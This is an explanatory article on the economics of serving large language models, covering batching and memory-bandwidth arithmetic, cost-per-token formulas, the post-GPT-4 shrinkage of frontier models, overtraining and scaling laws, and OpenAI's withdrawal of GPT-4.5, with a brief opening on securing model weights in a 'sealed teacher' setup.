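# Serving costs and the deployment of smaller AI models

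## What it costs to run a large language model

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three to four characters of English. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that a computer multiplies with the text at every step. Training the weights is a one-time expense, but running the model costs money for every token, and generally more per token for a model with more parameters. The companies that build these models, usually called labs, have often sold models smaller than the largest they could make.

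If labs already keep their largest models out of service because of the cost, locking those models away for security might lose them little revenue. But if the cost is only a mild deterrent, or falls as chips improve, a lab that locked up its best model would give up significant revenue. So the size and source of the cost matter, and the basic arithmetic is easy to do by hand.

### The sealed teacher

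A sealed teacher is a lab's most capable model, kept in a highly secured facility and used there to train cheaper models. The cheaper models, or derivatives, learn from the teacher's outputs, a method called distillation. Customers have access only to the derivatives.

The arrangement is meant to make theft harder, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that building a frontier model takes enormous computing power, training data and research, while a thief needs only enough chips to run the stolen model and a description of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The lab cannot monitor the copy or enforce its usage rules on it. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked and could not be recovered.

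The number of copies matters because a thief needs only one, so a lab that guards its main store of weights perfectly can still lose the model through a less secure copy. RAND therefore recommends gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems, and regards this as a precondition for many other protections. Serving a popular model makes this harder, because its weights must be on many chips that handle internet requests around the clock.

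The tension shows in Security Level 5, RAND's strictest benchmark. It describes a system that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At that level, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, "except for production use". A sealed teacher has no production use in this sense, so the lab would not need the exception for it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that would run models for users at Security Level 5, and judges that builders could start with proven technology. The design relies on limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, which would suit a consumer chatbot poorly. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

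Sealing a teacher model's weights would also leave the know-how behind them exposed. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a lab can centralise weights on secured servers, but its research techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

### From prompt to reply

An AI chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs, so the model's weights have to stay in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to the chip, while the model is in use. NVIDIA's H100, which many AI services run on, has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read 3.35 terabytes from it per second, according to the company's datasheet. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 of those 80 gigabytes. The operator has to split the weights of a much larger model across several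 chips, linked closely enough to work as a single machine.

When a request comes in, the chips first process the prompt, a phase called prefill. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chips can process all of its tokens in parallel and use each weight they fetch from memory on every token. Unless the prompt is very short, arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

Generating the reply is called decode, and it happens one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory again. Reading tens of gigabytes takes much longer than the arithmetic for one token, so memory speed limits how fast the model can generate text.

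A large language model takes much longer to write a reply than to read a prompt of the same length. Finn's *Inference Arithmetic* calculates both times for Llama 70B, an openly available model from Meta, running on two H100 chips with 64 people using it at once. In theory, the chips need about 37 milliseconds to read a prompt of 1,024 tokens and about 13 seconds to write a reply of that length.

Decode also depends on a second body of data, the KV cache. When the model processes a token, each of its layers (the successive stages of its computation) produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model uses to take account of that token when it processes later ones. The chips store these lists in the cache so that they do not have to recompute them for every new token. At each decode step, they read the conversation's whole cache and add one entry to it.

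The blog post *How fast can an LLM go?*, updated in July 2026, gives cache sizes for the same Llama model. Each token takes up about 164 kilobytes, so a conversation of 1,536 tokens needs about 250 megabytes. Sixty-four such conversations need 16 gigabytes, compared with 69 for the weights. That is tolerable, but the cache grows with both the length and the number of conversations. Its size also depends heavily on the model's design. The chip startup MatX calculated that an 8-billion-parameter model with an older form of attention, the mechanism that reads the cache, would need 280 gigabytes of cache for 128 requests of 8,192 tokens each, more than thirty times the size of its weights.

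The chips have to read the model's weights at every step, so using each reading to produce tokens for many people lowers the cost per token. This is called batching, and the batch size is the number of requests processed together. All the requests in a batch use the same weights, but each has its own KV cache, which other users' requests cannot share. Reiner Pope, the chief executive of MatX, said in an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Reiner Pope*, that the cost can be a thousand times higher without batching.

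Users hardly notice that they are sharing a batch with others. Pope compared the process to a train timetable, with a new batch leaving roughly every 20 milliseconds, whether or not it is full. A request that just misses one batch joins the next, so its first new token arrives after about 40 milliseconds at worst.

### Two formulas

Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, turned this description into a model of cost. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, starts with the simplest case: one chip, short conversations whose KV cache is small enough to ignore, and a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters for every token. The case needs five quantities:

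- N, the number of parameters
- p, the number of bytes that each parameter takes up
- M, the memory bandwidth of the chip, in bytes per second
- C, the speed of the chip, in arithmetic operations per second
- b, the batch size

The time between one token and the next, as a user sees it, is then

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ M) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

The term p × N ÷ M is the time the chip takes to read all the weights once, which is the same however many requests are in the batch. The term 2 × N × b ÷ C is the time it takes to do the arithmetic, which is one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each request in the batch. A chip can read and calculate at the same time, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two.

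Each step yields one token for every request in the batch. The chip time that a single token uses up is therefore

cost per token = time per token ÷ b = the larger of (p × N ÷ (b × M)) and (2 × N ÷ C)

The result is in chip-seconds, and multiplying it by the chip's rental price per second gives the cost in money. As the batch grows, the time spent reading the weights is shared among more tokens, so each token's share approaches zero. The arithmetic time per token stays the same because every token needs its own arithmetic, so the total per token can't fall below 2 × N ÷ C, however large the batch.

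The best batch size is the one at which reading and arithmetic take equally long. Setting p × N ÷ M equal to 2 × N × b ÷ C and solving for b gives

best batch size = p × C ÷ (2 × M)

Reducing the batch below a certain size raises the cost per token without speeding up answers, while increasing it beyond that size makes every user wait longer without lowering the cost per token. An operator with more requests than fit in a batch of that size therefore does better to send the extra ones to another chip.

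N cancels out of the last formula, so in this simple case the most efficient batch size does not depend on the size of the model, only on the ratio of a chip's arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth. Pope puts the best batch size at about 300 for most AI chips and says it has held reasonably steady over several generations of hardware because arithmetic speed and bandwidth have risen together. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, it is several times higher. He adds that in practice operators use two or three times the theoretical figure, since real machines fall short of their rated performance. A lab with millions of customers can still fill such batches easily.

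### A model with 70 billion parameters

The estimates below assume a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, running on a chip like the H100. The H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and can perform about 2×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA advertises nearly 4×10^15, but that figure relies on a shortcut for matrices in which many entries are zero. The estimates also use a rent of $2 an hour for the chip, the rate Erdil assumed in June 2025 and roughly the one Pope used in April 2026. Actual rents vary, and every dollar figure below rises or falls with them.

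Reading the weights for each token takes 70 billion bytes ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 21 milliseconds, so a user gets about 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.07 milliseconds, so when a chip serves one person, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. At $2 an hour, the chip generates about 172,000 tokens an hour, which works out to a cost of roughly $12 per million tokens.

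The best batch size is 2×10^15 ÷ (2 × 3.35×10^12), or about 300. Three hundred people can then use the chip at once, each at the same 48 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost about 4 cents.

| Batch size | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 48 | $11.61 |
| 10 | 21 ms | 48 | $1.16 |
| 100 | 21 ms | 48 | $0.12 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 48 | $0.04 |
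| 600 | 42 ms | 24 | $0.04 |

Every real service costs more than the four-cent minimum, in large part because of the KV cache. The weights take up 70 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte chip, leaving 10 gigabytes for the cache. At 164 kilobytes per token, that holds about 61,000 tokens of conversation, or about 200 for each of the 300 users, which is a few short paragraphs. To hold conversations of ordinary length, the operator has to spread the model over more chips than its weights alone would require.

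Erdil's full model accounts for the cache, network delays between chips, and chips sustaining only about 70% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 75% of their advertised bandwidth. It also assumes that a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, a common way to speed up decode. For Llama 3 70B at one byte per parameter, a service that balances speed against cost would spend $0.27 per million tokens, about seven times the floor. It would run on seven chips, with 136 requests in a batch and 107 tokens per second for each user. Finn's comparison with public benchmarks also shows a shortfall, with real systems running Llama 70B reaching between 20% and 50% of their theoretical output. The simple formulas are more reliable for comparing models than for predicting a bill.

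### Ten times larger

A model with 700 billion parameters can run on ten chips instead of one. Each chip holds a tenth of the weights, which is again 70 gigabytes, and reads its share in the same 21 milliseconds. The chips also divide the arithmetic, so the best batch size is still about 300 for the whole group of ten. Users see no difference in speed, but the rent is $20 an hour rather than $2 for the same number of tokens. A million tokens therefore cost ten times as much, about 39 cents at the best batch size and $116 for a lone user.

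The same ten chips could run ten copies of the smaller model and serve 3,000 people instead of 300. When a lab is short of chips, each person using the large model takes the place of ten who could have used the smaller one.

Erdil's full model gives similar results for two actual models. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly six times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B. With both at one byte per parameter, Erdil estimates that the larger model costs about five times as much to run, at $1.31 per million tokens compared with $0.27. It is also slower, at 61 tokens per second compared with 107.

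The slowdown comes from communication between chips, which the ten-chip example left out. Chips that share a model have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and they do no other work during the few millionths of a second each exchange takes. Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges, and eventually another chip makes the model slower. Erdil finds that the shortest possible time per token for a dense model grows roughly with the square root of its size. Google's measurements on its PaLM models fit this well, at 4 milliseconds per token for 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion. By that rule, a model ten times larger takes about three times as long per token at its fastest. Better links between chips reduce the delay, which is one reason for building larger scale-up systems (groups of chips wired together to act as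 one machine).

### What "expensive to serve" can mean

People may call a model expensive to serve because it needs a lot of memory. An operator needs at least nine H100s to hold a model with 700 billion one-byte parameters, even to answer a single question. This cost applies to each copy of the model and matters most to operators with few users or few chips. It may hardly matter when spread over a steady stream of full batches. A sparse model can need as much memory as a dense one of the same total size but do a small fraction of the arithmetic for each token.

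They may also mean that the model is slow. Slowness can drive customers away even if the tokens are cheap, but an operator can reduce some of it by spending more. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, mentioned coding services that stream tokens 2.5 times faster for six times the price. Pope attributed this mainly to smaller batches, which have fewer KV caches to read and need less arithmetic. Each step finishes sooner, but fewer customers share the cost of reading the weights. Finn's company, Doubleword, offers a discount to customers who can wait, because their jobs can go into much larger batches.

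People who call a large model expensive to run may mean that each token uses a lot of chip time. Chip time per token determines how much work a lab can get out of a fixed stock of chips, and for a dense model in full batches it rises in proportion to the number of parameters. Of the costs of running a model, it also bears most directly on whether a lab with plenty of customers would want to keep its largest model out of general service.

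These costs differ from the price on a lab's website. For openly available models, price stays fairly close to cost. In 2024 the hosting company Fireworks served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second and charged 90 cents per million tokens, which Erdil estimated was less than a twofold markup over chip rental alone. Fireworks had to keep its margin thin because any competitor could download the same weights and undercut it. A lab that is the only seller of a model can charge many times what the chips cost, or sell at a loss to win customers, and outsiders who see only the list price cannot easily tell which it is doing.

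## Why frontier models shrank after GPT-4

Until 2023, each generation of leading language models was far larger than the one before. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about 1.8 trillion. On that trend, the leading models of late 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion, but they were smaller than GPT-4. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion.

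OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so all three figures are outside estimates, and some are much less reliable than others.

### Estimating size from price and speed

The strongest evidence that models could shrink comes from those whose weights anyone can download. At the end of 2024, the best of these were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both beat the original GPT-4 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4 is thought to be sparse, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token, while the other two are dense. The difference in computation per token is therefore smaller than the total parameter counts suggest, but still large.

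Erdil had to infer the sizes of closed models from their prices and speeds. A low price and a high speed both suggest a small model. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo generated at most 55 tokens per second, while GPT-4o generated 100 to 150.

Erdil turned these figures into a parameter count by calculating the cost of running GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on NVIDIA's H200 chips at $3 an hour. Only versions much smaller than GPT-4 could comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second. The best-fitting size depended on OpenAI's markup over its chip costs, and Erdil's estimate was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion parameters. Erdil warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion.

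The size estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closer to a guess. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens, and Erdil conceded that a very efficient operator might just break even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. He arrived at the lower figure of 400 billion parameters by assuming that Anthropic charged well above cost and by taking into account that Sonnet hardly slowed down on prompts of 100,000 tokens.

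The cost model that Erdil published six months later can be used to check both estimates. According to it, H100 chips could run GPT-4 at no more than about 106 tokens per second at any price, and reaching that speed would take 460 of them. GPT-4o matched or exceeded that speed as an ordinary product, so it was almost certainly a lighter model. At 61 tokens per second, though, running GPT-4 would cost only $4.53 per million tokens by the same calculation, so Anthropic could have served a model as large as GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price with a gross margin of about 70%. The real margin would have been lower, since the calculation assumes short prompts and chips that are never idle, but Sonnet's price and speed alone do not show that Sonnet was a small model.

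A falling price is weaker evidence that a model shrank than a rising speed is. By Erdil's figures, storing each parameter in one byte instead of two roughly halves the cost of running Llama 3 70B, so OpenAI could in principle have cut its price from $60 to $30 without removing any parameters.

Inferring a model's size has become harder since then, because labs have changed how their models handle long prompts. Epoch AI measured in 2026 how long several models took to begin a reply. With 100,000 tokens already in the prompt, another 10,000 added 0.14 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.22 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With a million tokens in the prompt, the same addition took 0.32 seconds for Sol and still 0.22 for Opus. A ranking of the two models' sizes based on speed would therefore depend on the length of the prompt. The result also weakens one of the reasons for estimating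 Sonnet at 400 billion parameters, since a model of any size may stay fast on long prompts because of how its attention works.

### Four reasons to build smaller

The first of Erdil's four explanations for the shrinkage was demand. Labs had been sizing their models to get the most capability out of a given amount of training compute, which meant larger models as budgets grew. Then ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought in far more users than the labs had planned for. Once running a model costs at least as much as training it, a lab does better to overtrain, which means training a small model on more text than would be efficient if training were the only expense. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B, a model of the same size, on 15 trillion. Labs also distilled large models into small ones, and Erdil thought this was probably how GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were made.

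A second possible reason is that researchers revised their view of how large a model should be. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's quality from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The first influential one, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow roughly in step. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Labs that followed the new rule built smaller models and trained them on more text. However, Hoffmann's paper came out a year before GPT-4, so it may explain little of the later decrease in size.

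The third reason was the use of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Erdil used the example of ten hidden tokens for every one the user sees. A chatbot without hidden reasoning only has to generate text faster than a person reads. At Erdil's ratio, a lab pays for eleven tokens where it used to pay for one, and the user has to wait while the model generates the hidden ones. Both are reasons to make each token cheaper and faster to generate, and Erdil thought OpenAI in particular had shrunk its models for this purpose.

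Synthetic data, which is training text written by models, also meant that a lab with a growing training budget no longer had to spend the extra money on a larger model. Generating good text takes a lot of computing power, so a lab can use more of it per training token while keeping the model size and the number of tokens the same. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, learned in a similar way from games it had played against itself.

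Only two of the four causes, demand and reasoning, involve the cost of serving customers. The Chinchilla rule would have made models smaller even if nobody had used them, and synthetic data affects how a lab spends its training budget. The drop from 1.8 trillion parameters to 200 billion therefore overstates the pressure from serving costs, and there is no good way to divide the drop among the four causes.

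The pressure from demand has lasted longer than Erdil expected. Erdil thought spending on serving would probably grow more slowly after the first rush. In a May 2026 newsletter listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated the world's capacity for running models and found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

### The cost of a model over its lifetime

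How far should a lab shrink a model that it expects many people to use? Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked this out by adding the cost of serving to the Chinchilla scaling law. They counted arithmetic operations over a model's whole life:

total operations = 6 × N × T + 2 × N × S

N is the number of parameters, T is the number of training tokens, and S is the number of tokens the model processes for users, including their prompts. As in the earlier formulas, each served token takes 2 × N operations. Training takes about three times as many operations per token because, after each prediction, the computer also works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust every parameter.

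Serving a model takes as much arithmetic as training it when the number of tokens processed for users (S) is three times the number of training tokens (T), whatever the size of the model. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it would reach that point after processing 45 trillion for users.

The lab can choose a smaller N because quality depends on both size and data. In the Chinchilla law,

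loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ T^β

where loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Reducing N makes the second term larger, and the lab can make up for it by increasing T, which makes the third term smaller. It pays for the extra training text once, but it saves on the smaller model with every token it serves.

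Sardana and colleagues give the example of a lab that wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. It can get that quality by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text, and serving then takes 2.4×10^22 fewer operations. The net saving is 1.7×10^22 operations, or 17% of the total, so the longer training must add about 0.7×10^22.

The benefit of a smaller model grows with demand. A lab that wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens does best with a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. Training takes about 29% more arithmetic, but each served token takes 55% less, so the total falls by 28%. A lab that wants the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and expects to serve only 100 billion tokens has little to gain and should go no lower than 6 billion parameters.

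The case for a smaller model is stronger when measured in money than in arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory when generating replies, so each operation costs more than it does in training. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their rated arithmetic speed in training and 1% when generating replies. For a 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens, choosing the size without considering serving wastes only 1.3% of the arithmetic but adds 36% to the bill.

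One percent utilisation is low for a busy service with full batches. Erdil's calculations imply about 17% for Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter. If a lab pays the same for its chips in training and in serving, the break-even number of output tokens is three times the number of training tokens, multiplied by the ratio of serving utilisation to training utilisation. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the break-even points are as follows.

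| Utilisation when writing replies | Output tokens at which serving has cost as much as training |
|---|---|
| 50%, the same as in training | 45 trillion |
| 17% | about 15 trillion |
| 1% | about 0.9 trillion |

All of this depends on small models continuing to learn from far more text than usual. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule is about 20. The models kept improving across the whole range without leveling off, but more slowly than the Chinchilla law predicts when researchers fit it only to ordinary training runs. A lab relying on that fit would therefore overestimate the benefit of extra text and might make its model too small. The largest of the 47 models was about 1/300 the size of GPT-4.

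The formula limits what overtraining can achieve. The term A ÷ N^α stays the same however much text a model learns from, and with Hoffmann's constants, more text cannot bring a model to the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal one more than about ten times its size. GPT-4o was better than GPT-4 with perhaps an eighth of the parameters, which is close to that limit. The comparison is loose, because the law describes dense models and GPT-4 may not have followed the Chinchilla rule, but it suggests that overtraining alone could not have produced GPT-4o. OpenAI must also have had better data or methods, or a larger model for GPT-4o to learn from.

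A lab also has to choose a model's size before training, when it can only guess how many people will use the model. The calculation assumes that demand depends only on quality, but Sardana and colleagues note that a smaller model of equal quality might attract more users because it answers faster.

### What speed is worth

Speed gives labs a further reason to build small, and beyond a certain point they cannot make up for a large model by adding chips. A simplified version of Erdil's cost model leads to a formula for the shortest possible time per token of a large dense model:

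shortest time per token ≈ 3 × (L × r × t)^(2/3) × (p × N ÷ M)^(1/3)

L is the number of layers, r is the number of times the chips must combine their results in each layer, and t is the delay each time one chip passes data to the next. The second bracket, as before, is the time a single chip would need to read all the weights.

If a lab gives a model ten times as many parameters by widening every layer, without adding layers, the shortest time per token rises by a factor of the cube root of ten, or about 2.2. The cost per token at that top speed rises tenfold, in proportion to the parameter count. Labs usually add layers as well. In the models that Hoffmann's team trained, the number of layers grew roughly with the fourth root of the parameter count. With that growth included in the formula, the shortest time per token rises with the square root of the parameter count instead of the cube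 root, which the PaLM measurements support.

On either assumption, the delay grows much less than the cost. The full model gives an even smaller slowdown for two actual models, with top speeds of 189 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B and 122 for Llama 3.1 405B. The larger model has nearly six times the parameters but takes only about one and a half times as long per token. If each had to write 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning first, the user would wait about 16 seconds with the smaller model and 25 with the larger.

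Erdil also estimated how much customers value speed, using the speeds and prices that hosting companies offered for open models. The offers were consistent with a token's value to the customer rising with roughly the cube of its speed, so a service twice as fast would be worth about eight times as much per token. The estimate assumes that fast and slow tokens are interchangeable and that all customers are alike, so it is at best a rough average for the market in 2024.

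The prices of fast modes, which run the same model faster for an extra charge, suggest that the cube rule overstates the value of speed. Under that rule, a model that runs 2.5 times faster should be worth nearly sixteen times the ordinary price. The coding services that Patel described in April 2026 charged six times the ordinary price for that speed-up, and Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 5 costs only double. Competition may hold these prices down, so some buyers would probably pay more, but many others stay with the ordinary mode and evidently would not pay even double.

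A lab with a fast mode can offer speed without replacing its large model. A large model also runs faster when a small model drafts tokens for it. Erdil estimates that, at a given cost per token, this doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B but raises that of the smaller Llama 3 70B by only two-thirds. Some labs nevertheless offer smaller models mainly for their speed, as OpenAI does with Codex-Spark, a coding model. Speed is a stronger reason to add a small model than to withdraw a large one.

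### Less training compute than outsiders thought

In December 2026 Anthropic released figures that bear on the size of its recent models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress, or better training methods, has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

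backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted Kaplan's remark that many of the models used considerably less. According to the same post, Anthropic also made clear that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

A cap on training compute limits the product of model size and training data. Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter for each token, so 10^26 operations are enough to train any one of the following models. When some of that compute goes to reinforcement learning, the rest covers somewhat less text.

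| Active parameters | Training tokens at 10^26 operations | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 167 trillion | 1,670 |
| 450 billion | 37 trillion | 82 |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 17 |
| 2 trillion | 8 trillion | 4 |

A model with 2 trillion active parameters would fit under the cap, but only with a fifth of the training text that Chinchilla's rule recommends, so a smaller model trained on more text would be better. Under that rule, which calls for 20 tokens per parameter, the largest sensible model has about 900 billion active parameters. A lab that overtrains to reduce serving costs would build a much smaller model.

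The number of active parameters doesn't determine the total, because a sparse model can have several times as many parameters as it uses for each token without needing much more arithmetic to train. The cap also applies to most of the year's Claude models, but the exceptions may be the largest. When a larger model has written some of a student model's training text, the student's operation count is weak evidence of the teacher's size.

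Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who replied to backslashN, lowered an estimate of the active parameters in Anthropic's Opus 4.x models from about 650 billion to 450 billion after reading Kaplan's figures. The new guess assumes about 60 training tokens per parameter, which implies roughly 7×10^25 operations to train the model. It also depends on Anthropic's profit margins and how fully the company uses its chips, neither of which outsiders can observe. Nesov thinks training Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations.

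The release also included models that improved with little change in their basic training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital reported that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A lab that can raise a model's score through reinforcement learning is under less pressure to build a larger model to stay competitive, and each token costs about as much to serve as before. A whole answer may still cost more if the improved model reasons for longer.

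GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI sold for a time, had a better pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the same index, 137 against 149. Small gaps on the index may mean little because Anthropic tested the models under different settings, but this 12-point gap is wider than the one between the first and last of the three Sonnets.

### The forecast of a return to size

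Erdil did not expect the shrinkage to last. The Chinchilla correction could happen only once, and very small models might lose track of what they were doing in long tasks, even if they reasoned for longer. Better chips would also make large models cheaper to run. Erdil gave about an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

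Nobody outside the labs can check that forecast, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude 4. It was probably right for Anthropic's larger models. Nesov's guess of 450 billion active parameters is for a sparse model, which is divided into parts called experts, that uses about one in eight of them. That implies a total of around 3 trillion parameters or more, well above GPT-4's 1.8 trillion. It is harder to say whether "most" models of that generation were larger, since labs release several sizes at once and the cheaper ones may be far smaller.

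If Nesov is roughly right, a model's price is no longer a good indication of its size. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, the successor to those models, according to Epoch AI. That is less than half what OpenAI charged for the original GPT-4.

Erdil also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation, a period that runs into 2028. The limit would be what customers could afford. Erdil estimated that 2024 hardware could already run a 100-trillion-parameter model at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. At that price the model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person for the task, and Erdil guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer.

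## GPT-4.5, a very large model sold and then withdrawn

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. It was the largest model the company had sold, and it answered without the hidden reasoning that models such as OpenAI's o1 do first. Developers could buy access through the API, which connects a model to other companies' software. ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could use it in ChatGPT. In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI called it "a very large and compute-intensive model" and warned developers that it might not stay in the API.

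Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan had to wait for GPT-4.5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a giant, expensive model" in a launch-day post and wrote that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models (quoted in TechPowerUp, 2025). OpenAI planned to add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then open the model to Plus subscribers.

GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 might vanish from the API, leaving developers in limbo*, so GPT-4.5 was 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output. It was modestly better at most everyday work. OpenAI's testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 57% of the time on everyday questions and 63% on professional ones.

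### The withdrawal

On April 14, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on July 14. It recommended the cheaper GPT-4.1, which it released the same day at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that GPT-4.1 offered "improved or similar performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost and latency". In TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5*, a spokesperson also said the company was dropping the model "to prioritize building future models".

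OpenAI's own test results bear out "many", but not "all".

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $150 | $8 | $10 | $60 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME '24) | 36.7% | 48.1% | 13.1% | 74.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 69.5% | 66.3% | 46.0% | 75.7% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 54.6% | 33.2% | 41.0% |
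| Following hard instructions (OpenAI's test) | 54.0% | 49.1% | 29.2% | 51.3% |

Some developers wanted the larger model anyway. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14* (2025), several wrote that no other model understood complicated requests as well. One suggested that OpenAI double the price and keep a couple of machines on standby, and others offered to pay more. OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

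GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for almost a year after OpenAI removed it from the API. In August 2025 Altman said that only Pro subscribers could use it because "it costs a lot of GPUs" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in late June 2026. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI put GPT-4.5 among older models "with limited usage" and wrote that retiring them would help it serve newer ones. Developers could buy access to the model for four and a half months, but its weights stayed on chips serving the public for sixteen months because ChatGPT kept running it.

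### An estimate of 120 GPUs per copy

OpenAI has not said how much hardware GPT-4.5 needed. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Glenn Lockwood (2026), who had worked at Microsoft on the infrastructure for training a very large model, estimated it from the model's price. He reasoned that GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o and that OpenAI's margin on it was probably no higher, so it needed 15 times as many GPUs. He assumed that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to fit on one server with eight H100s, which put GPT-4.5 at 15 servers, or 120 GPUs.

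Any price comparison for GPT-4.5 depends on which prices are used. In his notes *GPT-4.5*, Lockwood compared the model with the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used, which cost developers $5 for input and $15 for output.

| Price compared | GPT-4.5 costs | Implied GPUs per copy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's GPT-4o, output | 10 times as much | 80 |
| ChatGPT's GPT-4o, input | 15 times as much | 120 |
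| Standard GPT-4o, output | 15 times as much | 120 |
| Standard GPT-4o, input | 30 times as much | 240 |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the margins. The figure of 120 is too high if OpenAI set a high price to hold down demand while it was short of chips, and too low if it sold a research preview cheaply. Guesses about the number of active parameters allow a rough check. In Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article, Nathan Lambert put GPT-4.5 at about 600 billion and repeated a rumour of 60 billion for GPT-4o. With H100s at $2 an hour, the arithmetic alone would then cost at least 33 cents per million tokens for GPT-4.5 and 3 cents for GPT-4o. OpenAI charged about 450 times that minimum for GPT-4.5 and 300 times for GPT-4o. Because the guesses are so rough, those multiples are close enough to make equal margins plausible.

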